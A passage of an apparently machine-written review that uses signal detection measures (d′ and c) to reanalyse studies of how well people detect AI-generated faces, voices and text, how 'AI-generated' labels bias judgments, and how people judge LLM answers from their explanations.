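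All three groups had hit rates below 50%, but for different reasons. The super-recognisers couldn't tell the two kinds of face apart (d′ = 0.02), and their low hit rate came from a bias towards answering "real" (c = 0.32). The controls had a similar bias, but their d′ was also negative, at −0.49 for the paid group and −0.47 for the volunteers, which means they called synthetic faces "real" more often than real ones. A paid control with the same criterion and a d′ of zero would have identified about 37% of the synthetic faces. So most of the gap between the paid group's 31% hit rate and 50% came from the bias towards "real", and the rest came from the negative d′.

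The below-chance result comes from *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), which reanalysed an experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid. People in that experiment had seemed unable to tell synthetic faces from real ones. Separating the faces by race revealed a reversal that the overall average had hidden. People judged White synthetic faces to be human 69.5% of the time and real White faces 52.2% of the time, a d′ of −0.59. For other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%.

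Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human (d′ = −0.49). The difference between these two rates establishes the effect. Miller and colleagues also compared 65.9% with 50%, but 50% is not the chance level here, just as it was not for GPT-4 in the two-party Turing test.

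Miller and colleagues argue that people mistake synthetic faces for real ones because the generator produces unusually average faces. About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2, the generator behind these images, were White, so it learned what is typical of White faces especially well. An average face seems familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign that a face is real. In a second experiment with 610 people, Miller and colleagues identified such attributes and found that a machine-learning model could use them to classify the faces accurately, whereas people drew the wrong conclusion from them. Those who made the most errors on synthetic faces also tended to be the most confident. *When fakes feel real* reports the same illusion in younger and older adults, with a stronger effect in the older group.

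### What five minutes of training changed

Gray and colleagues gave new groups of super-recognisers and paid controls about five minutes of training. The training covered rendering errors, or artefacts, in six synthetic faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the skin oddly. Participants then judged ten practice faces, with feedback after each, and looked at the examples again. The false-alarm rates below are approximations calculated from the average d′ and c using z(F) = −c − d′/2.

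| | Synthetic faces called "not real" (H) | Photographs called "not real" (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Paid controls, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Paid controls, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Both measures changed in both groups. Discrimination improved significantly, though the paid controls only rose from below chance to about chance, meaning they were no longer misled by the synthetic faces but still couldn't identify them.

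The super-recognisers' c fell because the neutral point moved, not because they grew more suspicious. They caught far more synthetic faces after training and rejected no more photographs than before. If training makes synthetic faces look more suspicious, the synthetic curve moves to the right and the neutral point moves half as far, so a rater who treats photographs exactly as before ends up with a lower c. The super-recognisers' d′ rose by 0.71, which alone would lower c by 0.36, and the actual drop was 0.34. For the paid controls, the same shift would explain a drop of 0.21, but c fell by 0.35. They had also become somewhat more willing to say "not real", and wrongly rejected about 51% of photographs instead of 46%.

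Gray and colleagues checked the gain in discrimination by testing new participants on a forced-choice version, in which general suspicion can't help. Untrained super-recognisers were right 54% of the time and trained ones 64%. Among paid controls, untrained participants were right 42% of the time and trained ones 48%. Training raised d′ by 0.39 for super-recognisers and 0.23 for controls. These gains were a little over half as large as in the first experiment, but the overall effect of training was still significant.

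These comparisons use separately recruited groups, which may have differed in other ways. For example, Gray and colleagues excluded 27 untrained super-recognisers from the first experiment for failing attention checks, but only 7 trained ones. Trained participants also took nearly twice as long over each face, so part of the gain may come from looking more carefully. However, slower participants were not reliably more accurate in three of the four groups in the table.

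### More fakes caught, more photographs rejected

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested the same 237 people before and after training. Participants judged 16 photographs and 16 synthetic faces, had a training session, judged 32 new faces, and were then trained and tested once more. One group learned about artefacts. Another saw real faces next to synthetic faces of the same race and gender, to illustrate how a generator works. A third group did both.

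After the first session, participants recognised 71.3% of the synthetic faces, up from 52.0%. Their accuracy on photographs fell from 64% to 59.2%. Chen and colleagues analysed accuracy, not d′ and c, but the percentages can be converted:

- Before training, H = 0.52 and F = 0.36, so d′ = 0.41 and c = 0.15.
- After training, H = 0.71 and F = 0.41, so d′ = 0.80 and c = −0.17.

Participants became better at telling AI-generated images from real ones and also more suspicious. Their false alarm rate rose from 36% to 41%. Greater suspicion alone would have raised their hit rate from 52% to about 57%, so the remaining 14 points of the increase came from better discrimination.

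After a second training session, d′ slipped to about 0.70 and accuracy on photographs fell again, to 56.8%. Most of that fall came from the group that had studied only artefacts, whose accuracy dropped from 59.1% to 54%, while the other two groups stayed within about a point of their earlier scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that the artefact-only group became biased because its training contained no real faces. This is plausible, and adding real examples is an easy precaution, but the evidence is weak because the group's overall decline was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

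All the training examples came from StyleGAN3, but converting the scores to d′ suggests that training helped about equally with faces from the older StyleGAN2, which made up half of the synthetic test faces. After the first session, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.2 for StyleGAN3 faces and from about 0 to 0.45 for StyleGAN2 faces. Chen and colleagues concluded that the new skill had not carried over well because participants recognised far fewer of the StyleGAN2 faces, but those faces were harder from the start.

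### Intelligence analysts and a misread coefficient

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, reported that training can work without this drawback. They gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute presentation on artefacts, with 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The test images included portraits and whole scenes, and the AI-generated ones came from diffusion models, the technology behind most text-to-image systems. Each analyst judged 40 images before the presentation and 40 after, which gave 2,544 usable judgments.

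In a simple before-and-after test, scores may rise because the second set of images is easier. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the images into sets A and B. Half of the analysts saw A before training and B after, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. Comparing untrained and trained analysts' scores on the same set then removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the sets.

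Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4. They also report a 14-point gain on real images and conclude that these drove the improvement. But their published regression gives the accuracy for each set before and after training, to within a point or two, and it shows a different result:

| Images | Before training | After training | Change |
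|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, all | 72% | 78% | +6 |
| Set B, all | 68% | 73% | +5 |
| Set A, real | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| Set B, real | 61% | 63% | +2 |
| Set A, AI-generated | 78% | 87% | +9 |
| Set B, AI-generated | 77% | 84% | +7 |

On the same images, accuracy rose by about 5.5 points after training, not 9. The gain was larger on AI-generated images (8 points) than on real ones (3 points). The 9-point figure is the regression's interaction term, which is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Analysts who saw set B first and then set A improved by 10 points, from 68% to 78%, while those who saw A first improved by 1 point, from 72% to 73%. If set A is easier, the first improvement is the training effect plus the difference in difficulty, and the second is the training effect minus that difference. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives twice the difference in difficulty,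 while averaging them gives the training effect, 5.5 points.

Kamali and colleagues used the same term to estimate a 39.8-point gain on portraits, where accuracy before training was 69.3%. That would put accuracy after training at about 109%, which is impossible.

Their signal detection analysis doesn't have this problem, because it averages over both orders. d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and c fell by 0.12, which was not significant (p = 0.23). The percentages in the table give almost the same changes, 0.39 and −0.11. So the results still support the main conclusion that the analysts got better at telling the images apart. They also wrongly flagged slightly fewer real images, about 33% instead of 36%, whereas Chen's participants flagged more.

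With only 32 people, the estimates are imprecise. If the p-values come from ordinary paired tests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.13 to 0.59 for the gain in d′ and about −0.32 to 0.08 for the change in c. Kamali and colleagues state that training did not make analysts more willing to call images fake, but their data don't rule out a shift in c as large as the −0.32 that Chen and colleagues found.

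Counterbalancing also does not control for practice. Every analyst had judged 40 images before the second test. An untrained group that took both tests would have shown how much practice mattered, but neither this study nor Chen's experiment had one. Practice probably explains little, since Nightingale and Farid's participants did not improve during their test even with feedback after every face.

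### Which artefacts, and for how long

Training people to spot artefacts can only work if the images contain those artefacts. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, examined 100 faces from each of five generators and recorded the visible errors. Misshapen or surplus teeth, like the middle tooth in Gray's training, appeared in more than a fifth of the StyleGAN3 faces but in none of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5 faces. The GPT-5 faces more often had overly smooth hair.

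Guo and colleagues then trained 524 people, giving some general advice and others advice about a particular generator. Accuracy improved in most conditions, and the specific advice generally produced somewhat larger gains. Among the 342 participants who were tested again five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. Faces from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Chen's participants found StyleGAN3 faces much easier to detect than StyleGAN2 faces, although Gray and colleagues had attributed the low scores in their study to StyleGAN3 being newer. The choice of images probably matters more than the version number. Chen's StyleGAN2 faces came from Nightingale and Farid's collection, which had no obvious artefacts.

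Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, describe artefact training as largely ineffective and use people's overall impressions of faces instead. That description is too harsh, since artefact training raised d′ by 0.4 or more in super-recognisers and in Chen's participants. But the lead researcher reasonably objects, in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. Training tested on unselected images may therefore work less well against someone who picks the most convincing of a hundred images.

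### AI models that see more and lean further

*Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on the same task. The 1,667 adults each judged 20 portraits, half of them photographs and half recreations by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. The 19 models judged 198 portraits from the same pool. People and models first saw the same four labelled examples.

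| | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in their 20s | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.8% | 3.13 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |

Claude Fable 5 discriminated much better than people in their 20s but was no more accurate. It correctly identified all 132 AI-generated portraits but also labelled 23% of the photographs as AI-generated. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, its accuracy would have been about 96%. Its exact d′ depends on the correction for a hit rate of 1, but the lower end of its confidence interval (3.10) is still well above the d′ for people in their 20s.

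Bias can even give the better discriminator the lowest accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 called 87% of the portraits AI and was right 64% of the time, compared with 66% for people in their 60s. But its hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.3. The people in their 60s were nearly unbiased, so their 66% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8.

Across the 19 models, c ranged from −1.10 to 1.45, while every human age group averaged close to zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that people balance suspicion and trust in a way the models do not. This comparison is biased in people's favour because it compares the average of hundreds of people with individual models, and suspicious and trusting people cancel out in an average.

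Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent video clips each, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. People were right 62.5% of the time, with a d′ of 0.66 and an average response bias (c) of 0.02. But individual values of c ran from −1.64 to 1.64, with a standard deviation of 0.41. With so few clips per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3, so only part of the spread reflects real differences between people.

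### Voices and other generators

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played recordings of 40 people mixed with 40 artificial voices from ElevenLabs. The artificial voices were generic for one group of 50 listeners and clones of the 40 speakers for another group of 50. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, later used the same clones and faces from the diffusion model Adobe Firefly to test 172 people on both voices and faces.

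Both teams treated the human items as the signal, so the table reverses the sign of their c to make positive values always mean a lean towards "real" or "human".

| AI-generated items | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| White faces, StyleGAN2 (Miller) | −0.49 | 0.22 |
| Faces, StyleGAN3 (Gray, untrained paid controls) | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Faces, Adobe Firefly (Ivory) | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Generic voices, ElevenLabs (Lavan) | 1.30 | 0.38 |
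| Cloned voices, ElevenLabs (Lavan) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Cloned voices, ElevenLabs (Ivory) | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Listeners could usually recognise a generic artificial voice but could hardly tell a cloned voice from a real person's, although the same company made both kinds of artificial voice. The Firefly faces produced no reversal, so the illusion that Miller and colleagues found does not occur with all AI-generated faces. The rows also differ in more than the generator. For example, Ivory's participants saw each face for under three seconds, while Miller's could look for as long as they liked.

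Lavan's two groups heard the same 40 human recordings. The group that heard them among generic voices judged 81% to be human, compared with only 62% for the group that heard them among clones. The line between "human" and "AI" moved by more than half a standard deviation of the bell curves. Yet c hardly changed, because the clones sounded more human than the generic voices, which moved the neutral point too. When the artificial items in a test change, c can stay nearly constant even if people treat the real items very differently. Studies therefore need to report the false-alarm rate alongside c.

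Ivory and colleagues also asked whether people who are good at spotting synthetic faces are also good at spotting synthetic voices. The link was not quite significant (p = 0.053), and a person's d′ for faces explained only about 2% of the variation in d′ for voices. Each participant judged just 40 faces and 40 voices, so noise in the individual scores would hide part of any real connection.

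## Labelling content as AI-generated

Training can make people more suspicious of every image. A label such as "AI-generated" directs that suspicion at particular items. These labels are becoming common. Companies in the EU have had to label authentic-looking AI content since 2 August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Unlike a reference label, this kind of source label identifies who or what made an item, which may change how raters judge it.

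### The same text under different labels

In an early demonstration, *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), online workers compared a human-written text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. The three experiments asked them to choose the more readable of two Wikipedia introductions, the better summary of a news article or the more persuasive paragraph on a controversial topic. Some workers saw no source labels, some saw correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated") and some saw the labels swapped. Each experiment collected 1,800 choices per condition.

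Workers who saw no labels also guessed which text a person had written. They were wrong 49.9% of the time for rephrasing, 50.1% for persuasion and 43.1% for summaries. Their 56.9% accuracy on summaries corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, which is small but too large to be chance with 1,800 guesses. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that people could not tell the sources apart therefore isn't quite true of the summaries.

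In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) later used the same three conditions with 556 people and 13 AI models. Their material was Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles. Participants compared Queneau's passages with GPT-4's versions and chose which better matched a given style.

| Share choosing the human-written text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Average of correct and swapped |
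|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 48.2% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 47.7% |
| Literary style, people | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 45.4% |
| Literary style, AI models | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% | 53.1% |

In the first three rows, correct labels raised the human text's share by 15 to 16 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a preference of over 30%, which is the relative increase. When they swapped the labels, people favoured the AI's text, and the human text's share fell by 17 to 22 points.

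Averaging the correct and swapped conditions cancels out the label's effect, and the result is within three points of the unlabelled share in every row. People who saw labels therefore still responded to the texts much as people without labels did, but with a constant shift towards whichever text was labelled as human. This is a response bias, similar to a preference for the answer on the left.

Swapping the labels changed the choices of Haverals and Martin's human participants by 14 points, compared with 32 to 37 points in the earlier experiments. Matching a passage to a named style is a narrower task than deciding which text is better, so the label may influence it less. The AI models' choices shifted by 34 points, so replacing the human judges with AI ones would have made the bias worse.

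### Labels on true and false posts

These experiments can't show whether labels make people's judgments less accurate, because there is no correct answer to which text is better. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, instead asked people whether claims were true. In April 2025 they showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. The posts combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images, with six posts for each combination. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. A third group saw one in three posts labelled wrongly, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

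The study had to include true claims with AI images, because if every AI image had come with a false claim, people who disbelieved every labelled post would have looked like better judges. The researchers couldn't find enough real posts like this, so they took AI images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make the claims true. One of these posts correctly reported that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*.

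With true claims as the signal and belief as the "yes" response, average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels (p = 0.046). Labels didn't help people tell true claims from false ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it. The average c was 0.47, which indicates a lean towards disbelief, and didn't differ significantly between the groups. The instructions asked participants to identify false claims, which may have encouraged this lean.

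Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that response bias can't explain the effects of the labels. But they calculated c across all 24 posts, which mixes posts with AI images and posts with human-made ones. Their regression coefficients make it possible to separate the two:

| Image | Claim | Change in the odds of belief when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | True | −20% |
| AI-generated | False | −19% |
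| Human-made | True | +4% (not significant) |
| Human-made | False | +17% |

For posts with AI images, the odds of belief fell by about a fifth whether the claim was true or false, which is almost entirely a change in criterion. Dividing changes in log-odds by 1.7 converts them approximately to z-scores. On that scale, c rose by about 0.13 and d′ hardly changed. For posts with human-made images, c fell by about 0.06, mostly because people believed more of the false claims. The two shifts largely cancel in the overall c, which is why the published analysis didn't detect them.

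The effects were modest in absolute terms. For example, people correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. They were also poor at noticing wrong labels. In the group with labelling errors, 72% said that some AI images lacked a label, but so did 67% of the group whose labels were all correct. Treating these figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of only 0.13.

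Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, had already found a similar shift for news headlines. They ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. The same label lowered the perceived accuracy of journalists' headlines by about as much. Marking a headline as false had about three times the effect of marking it as AI-generated.

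Labels had no detectable effect on the unlabelled items in these experiments, unlike in the survey of social media posts, so the evidence that labels make people trust unlabelled content more is mixed. The drop in belief for labelled items seems more general, and *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports it in a probability sample of UK adults.

### Who made it, whether it is true and whether it is good

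A source label shows only who made an item, not whether a claim is true or a work is good. But people's judgments of source, truth and quality are linked even when there are no labels.

*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed unlabelled posts to 785 people, mainly in the US, India and Singapore. Participants rated how likely each post was to be AI-generated, whether they believed it and whether they would share it. With AI content as the signal, the average d′ was 1.64. It was highest for social media posts that combined text and images (2.83) and lowest for text-only ones (0.87). Shen and colleagues call the average slightly better than random guessing, but a d′ of 1.64 with a neutral criterion would give 79% correct answers. Participants also leaned towards judging posts to be human-made.

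People were less willing to believe and share posts that they suspected of being AI-generated. Suspicion may have lowered belief, but disbelief may also have caused suspicion, since a common reason for calling a news post AI-generated was that it seemed untrue. Shen and colleagues also report that AI content scored lower on trustworthiness, which they define as the belief rating minus the AI-likelihood rating. By this definition, suspecting that AI made a post lowers its trustworthiness even if people fully believe it. The lower score therefore comes partly from people recognising AI content.

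Judgments of who made a work are also tied to how much people like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named a favourite. Participants had judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. With human-made pictures as the signal, the response criterion (c) was 0.66 lower for favourites and sensitivity (d′) only 0.16 higher. The link was about equally strong for AI-generated and human-made favourites, so it didn't come from people recognising good human art. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 80% of those who did believed that a human had made it.

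Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the same link in data from an earlier poetry experiment. Readers who didn't know who wrote the poems rated the AI-written ones 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human-written ones 4.18. They also called the AI poems human more often (61% against 55%). But the same poem scored 0.89 points higher with readers who thought a human had written it than with readers who thought it was AI. Other readers rated the poems 0.81 points higher when told they were by named poets than when told they were by an AI program.

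Hiding the source doesn't stop people from forming a belief about it. In the unlabelled condition of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, workers guessed which text was human-written before saying which they preferred, so their preferences may have reflected those guesses.

### When the source is fair evidence

A shift in c can be justified. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes evidence about an item from the category that a label assigns it to, but the category is also useful evidence if its members are more often false or badly made.

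Signal detection theory shows how much a label should matter. If p is the share of signal items and both kinds of error are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct verdicts is

**c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′**

When half of the posts are true, the best c is 0. If only 40% of labelled posts are true and d′ is 0.45, the best c for those posts is 0.90. The small difference in base rates justifies a large shift because people can barely tell true claims from false ones from their content. By the same formula, the shift of about 0.13 in the survey would be best for someone who thought that an AI label lowered the odds of a claim being true by only 6%.

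In the survey, half of the labelled posts were true, so the ideal shift was zero. Participants didn't know that. They may reasonably have expected labelled posts to be false more often, as they might be on a real platform, and applied that expectation to a survey where it didn't hold.

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment supports this more charitable reading. When they told people that AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft, the label had no significant effect. The penalty remained when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and it was about as large when they gave no explanation. People seem to have assumed that the label meant AI wrote the article without human supervision, and to have objected to that. However, the experiment didn't test whether such articles are less accurate. In the first experiment, people who saw no labels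 rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the journalists' versions.

Evidence from book reviews is also ambiguous. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that reviewers who suspected AI authorship complained more about shallow content and poor presentation. We would expect this if AI-written books were worse, but also if readers assumed any bad book was AI-written.

The label's effect on readability judgments is harder to defend. Workers had both paragraphs in front of them, so knowing the source could add little, yet swapping the labels changed the human text's share by 33 points. Prejudice seems a more likely explanation, although some workers may have thought that the researchers wanted them to use the labels. In art and fiction, the label may matter for other reasons. *Know Your Author* (2026) proposes that readers infer quality from effort and so mark down a story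 that took seconds to generate. Some people may also value human authorship in itself, which isn't a mistake about quality.

An experiment could separate a reasonable prior from prejudice by controlling how reliable each source is. Many label studies use only human-made items, so they can measure the effect of the label but not real differences between the sources. A better design would include items from both sources, tell raters how often each source is right, and give feedback after every judgment. The sources would be equally reliable in one condition, and the AI would be more reliable in another. Raters with a reasonable prior should stop penalising AI items in the first condition and start favouring them in the second, while prejudiced raters would keep marking them down in both. Raters with a higher d′ should also rely less on the label, because the formula divides by d′.

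*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly compares how far people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation with how far they should under Bayes' rule. This benchmark is correct only if the recommendation is independent of what the person has already seen, or if the calculation allows for the overlap. Likewise, a reader who has already marked a text down for sounding like a machine shouldn't mark it down again by the full amount on learning from a label that a machine wrote it.

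## Judging an AI answer from its explanation

Chatbots explain their answers, and someone who can't check an answer often has little else to judge it by. A good explanation could help that person tell right answers from wrong ones, but it could also just make every answer more convincing.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the US to read an AI model's answers to 40 questions, along with its explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Each participant saw answers from only one of three models, all now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional subjects. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

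### What the models knew and what people could tell

The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), with right answers as the signal, depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so being generous to every answer doesn't change a rater's AUC. The figures for people come from the 122 participants who read the models' default explanations.

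| | AUC, model's confidence | d′ | AUC, people's confidence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.96 | 0.589 | 0.32 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.94 | 0.602 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 1.10 | 0.593 | 0.33 |

The d′ values come from solving AUC = Φ(d′/√2) for d′. For GPT-3.5 and the people who judged it:

**Model: d′ = √2 × z(0.751) = 1.414 × 0.678 = 0.96**

**People: d′ = √2 × z(0.589) = 1.414 × 0.225 = 0.32**

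Converting AUC to d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, so the AUCs are more reliable. On either measure, people did only slightly better than guessing, and their d′ was about a third of the model's. With GPT-3.5, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

As in the Turing tests, poor discrimination could mean that the explanations contained few clues or that people missed them. Without a classifier or a group of experts reading the same explanations, the low AUCs can't show which happened here.

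The size of the gap is also uncertain for a technical reason. The AUC formula printed in Steyvers and colleagues' paper gives no credit for ties, whereas the usual method counts a tie as half. People tend to repeat round numbers such as 80%, which creates ties, so if the analysis used the printed formula, it understated how well they discriminated.

### Calibration and discrimination

A rater is well calibrated if the answers they rate at 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other rating. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. Suppose three people rate the same 100 answers, of which 50 are right:

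- Ann rates every answer at 50%.
- Ben rates every right answer at 95% and every wrong one at 85%.
- Cara rates 50 answers at 80%, of which 40 are right, and the other 50 at 20%, of which 10 are right.

| | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Cara | 0 | 0.80 |

The calibration error is the average gap between a rater's stated confidence and the share of answers given that confidence that were right. Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for finding mistakes. Ben is very overconfident, but anyone who knows his habits can read 85% as "wrong" and always be correct. Relabelling can therefore fix poor calibration, but it can't make Ann's ratings show which answers are wrong.

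People's calibration error was 0.264 for GPT-3.5 and 0.291 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.104 and 0.154 for the models' own confidence. For GPT-4o mini the errors were close, at 0.165 for people and 0.141 for the model, even though people discriminated no better with it than with the other models.

Like percent correct, calibration depends on the base rate. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to spread the models' confidence evenly, which brought in many hard ones. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who knew the first figure and rated every answer at 85% would have seemed overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the overconfidence about PaLM 2, which was right about half the time in both the full set and the experiment.

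The distinction between bias and discrimination also applies to models' confidence in their own answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports typical AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for model confidence on factual questions. In its simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 withholds its lowest-confidence answers. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Good calibration wouldn't reduce that loss, because it would match the model's confidence to how often it is right without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

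F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. Like accuracy, it can be high even when a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), accepting every answer gave an F1 of 0.89 and using a language model as judge gave 0.90, but their AUCs were 0.50 (chance) and 0.72.

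### Longer and more confident explanations

The other 179 participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study saw answers in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. Each answer began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while its answers without an explanation had about 9. Each participant saw a mixture of styles, and across participants each question appeared about equally often in every style.

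More confident wording strongly raised people's confidence for all three models. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. But a hundred extra words gave them no measurable help in telling which answers to believe. Their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, or a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means these data are about four times as likely if length makes no difference to discrimination as if it does.

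Both AUCs are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations, probably because the wording was misleading. The explanations were as likely to express certainty about a wrong answer as about a right one, so anyone who relied on that wording added noise to their evidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then discarded the ratings where the wording didn't match the model's actual confidence, to estimate what would happen if it always did. For example, when GPT-3.5's confidence was above 75%, they kept only the ratings from people who had happened to read that it was "sure".

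| | AUC, default explanations | AUC, matched wording | d′, default | d′, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Matching helps because it gives confident wording mostly to right answers. This raises the evidence for right answers more than for wrong ones, so the two curves move apart. In a further experiment with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching gave similar AUCs (0.678 and 0.689).

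The table somewhat overstates the gains, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data used to measure the gains. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which is still an improvement. No participant saw a set of answers in which the wording was linked to the model's confidence, although the announcement by UC Irvine (2025) describes it that way. People might give "I am not sure" more weight if they learned that it was a reliable warning.

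Better discrimination didn't lead to better answers. Participants who judged the multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to give better ones. The matched wording would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up.

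Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound more confident than the models are. Training on human preferences may reward long, convincing explanations, and a model that has already given an answer may then write whatever makes that answer seem likely.

### Reasoning traces from a newer model

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before answering. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, so few could check the answers. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers. One group of 25 saw only the answers, while each of four other groups of 25 also saw a different kind of explanation.

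Palod and colleagues report precision, recall and accuracy, which are enough to calculate the hit and false-alarm rates. Correct answers are the signal, so a negative criterion c means raters are biased towards accepting answers.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
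| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read arguments for and against, as measured by d′. Both groups were right 60.4% of the time, though they differed in how readily they accepted an answer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

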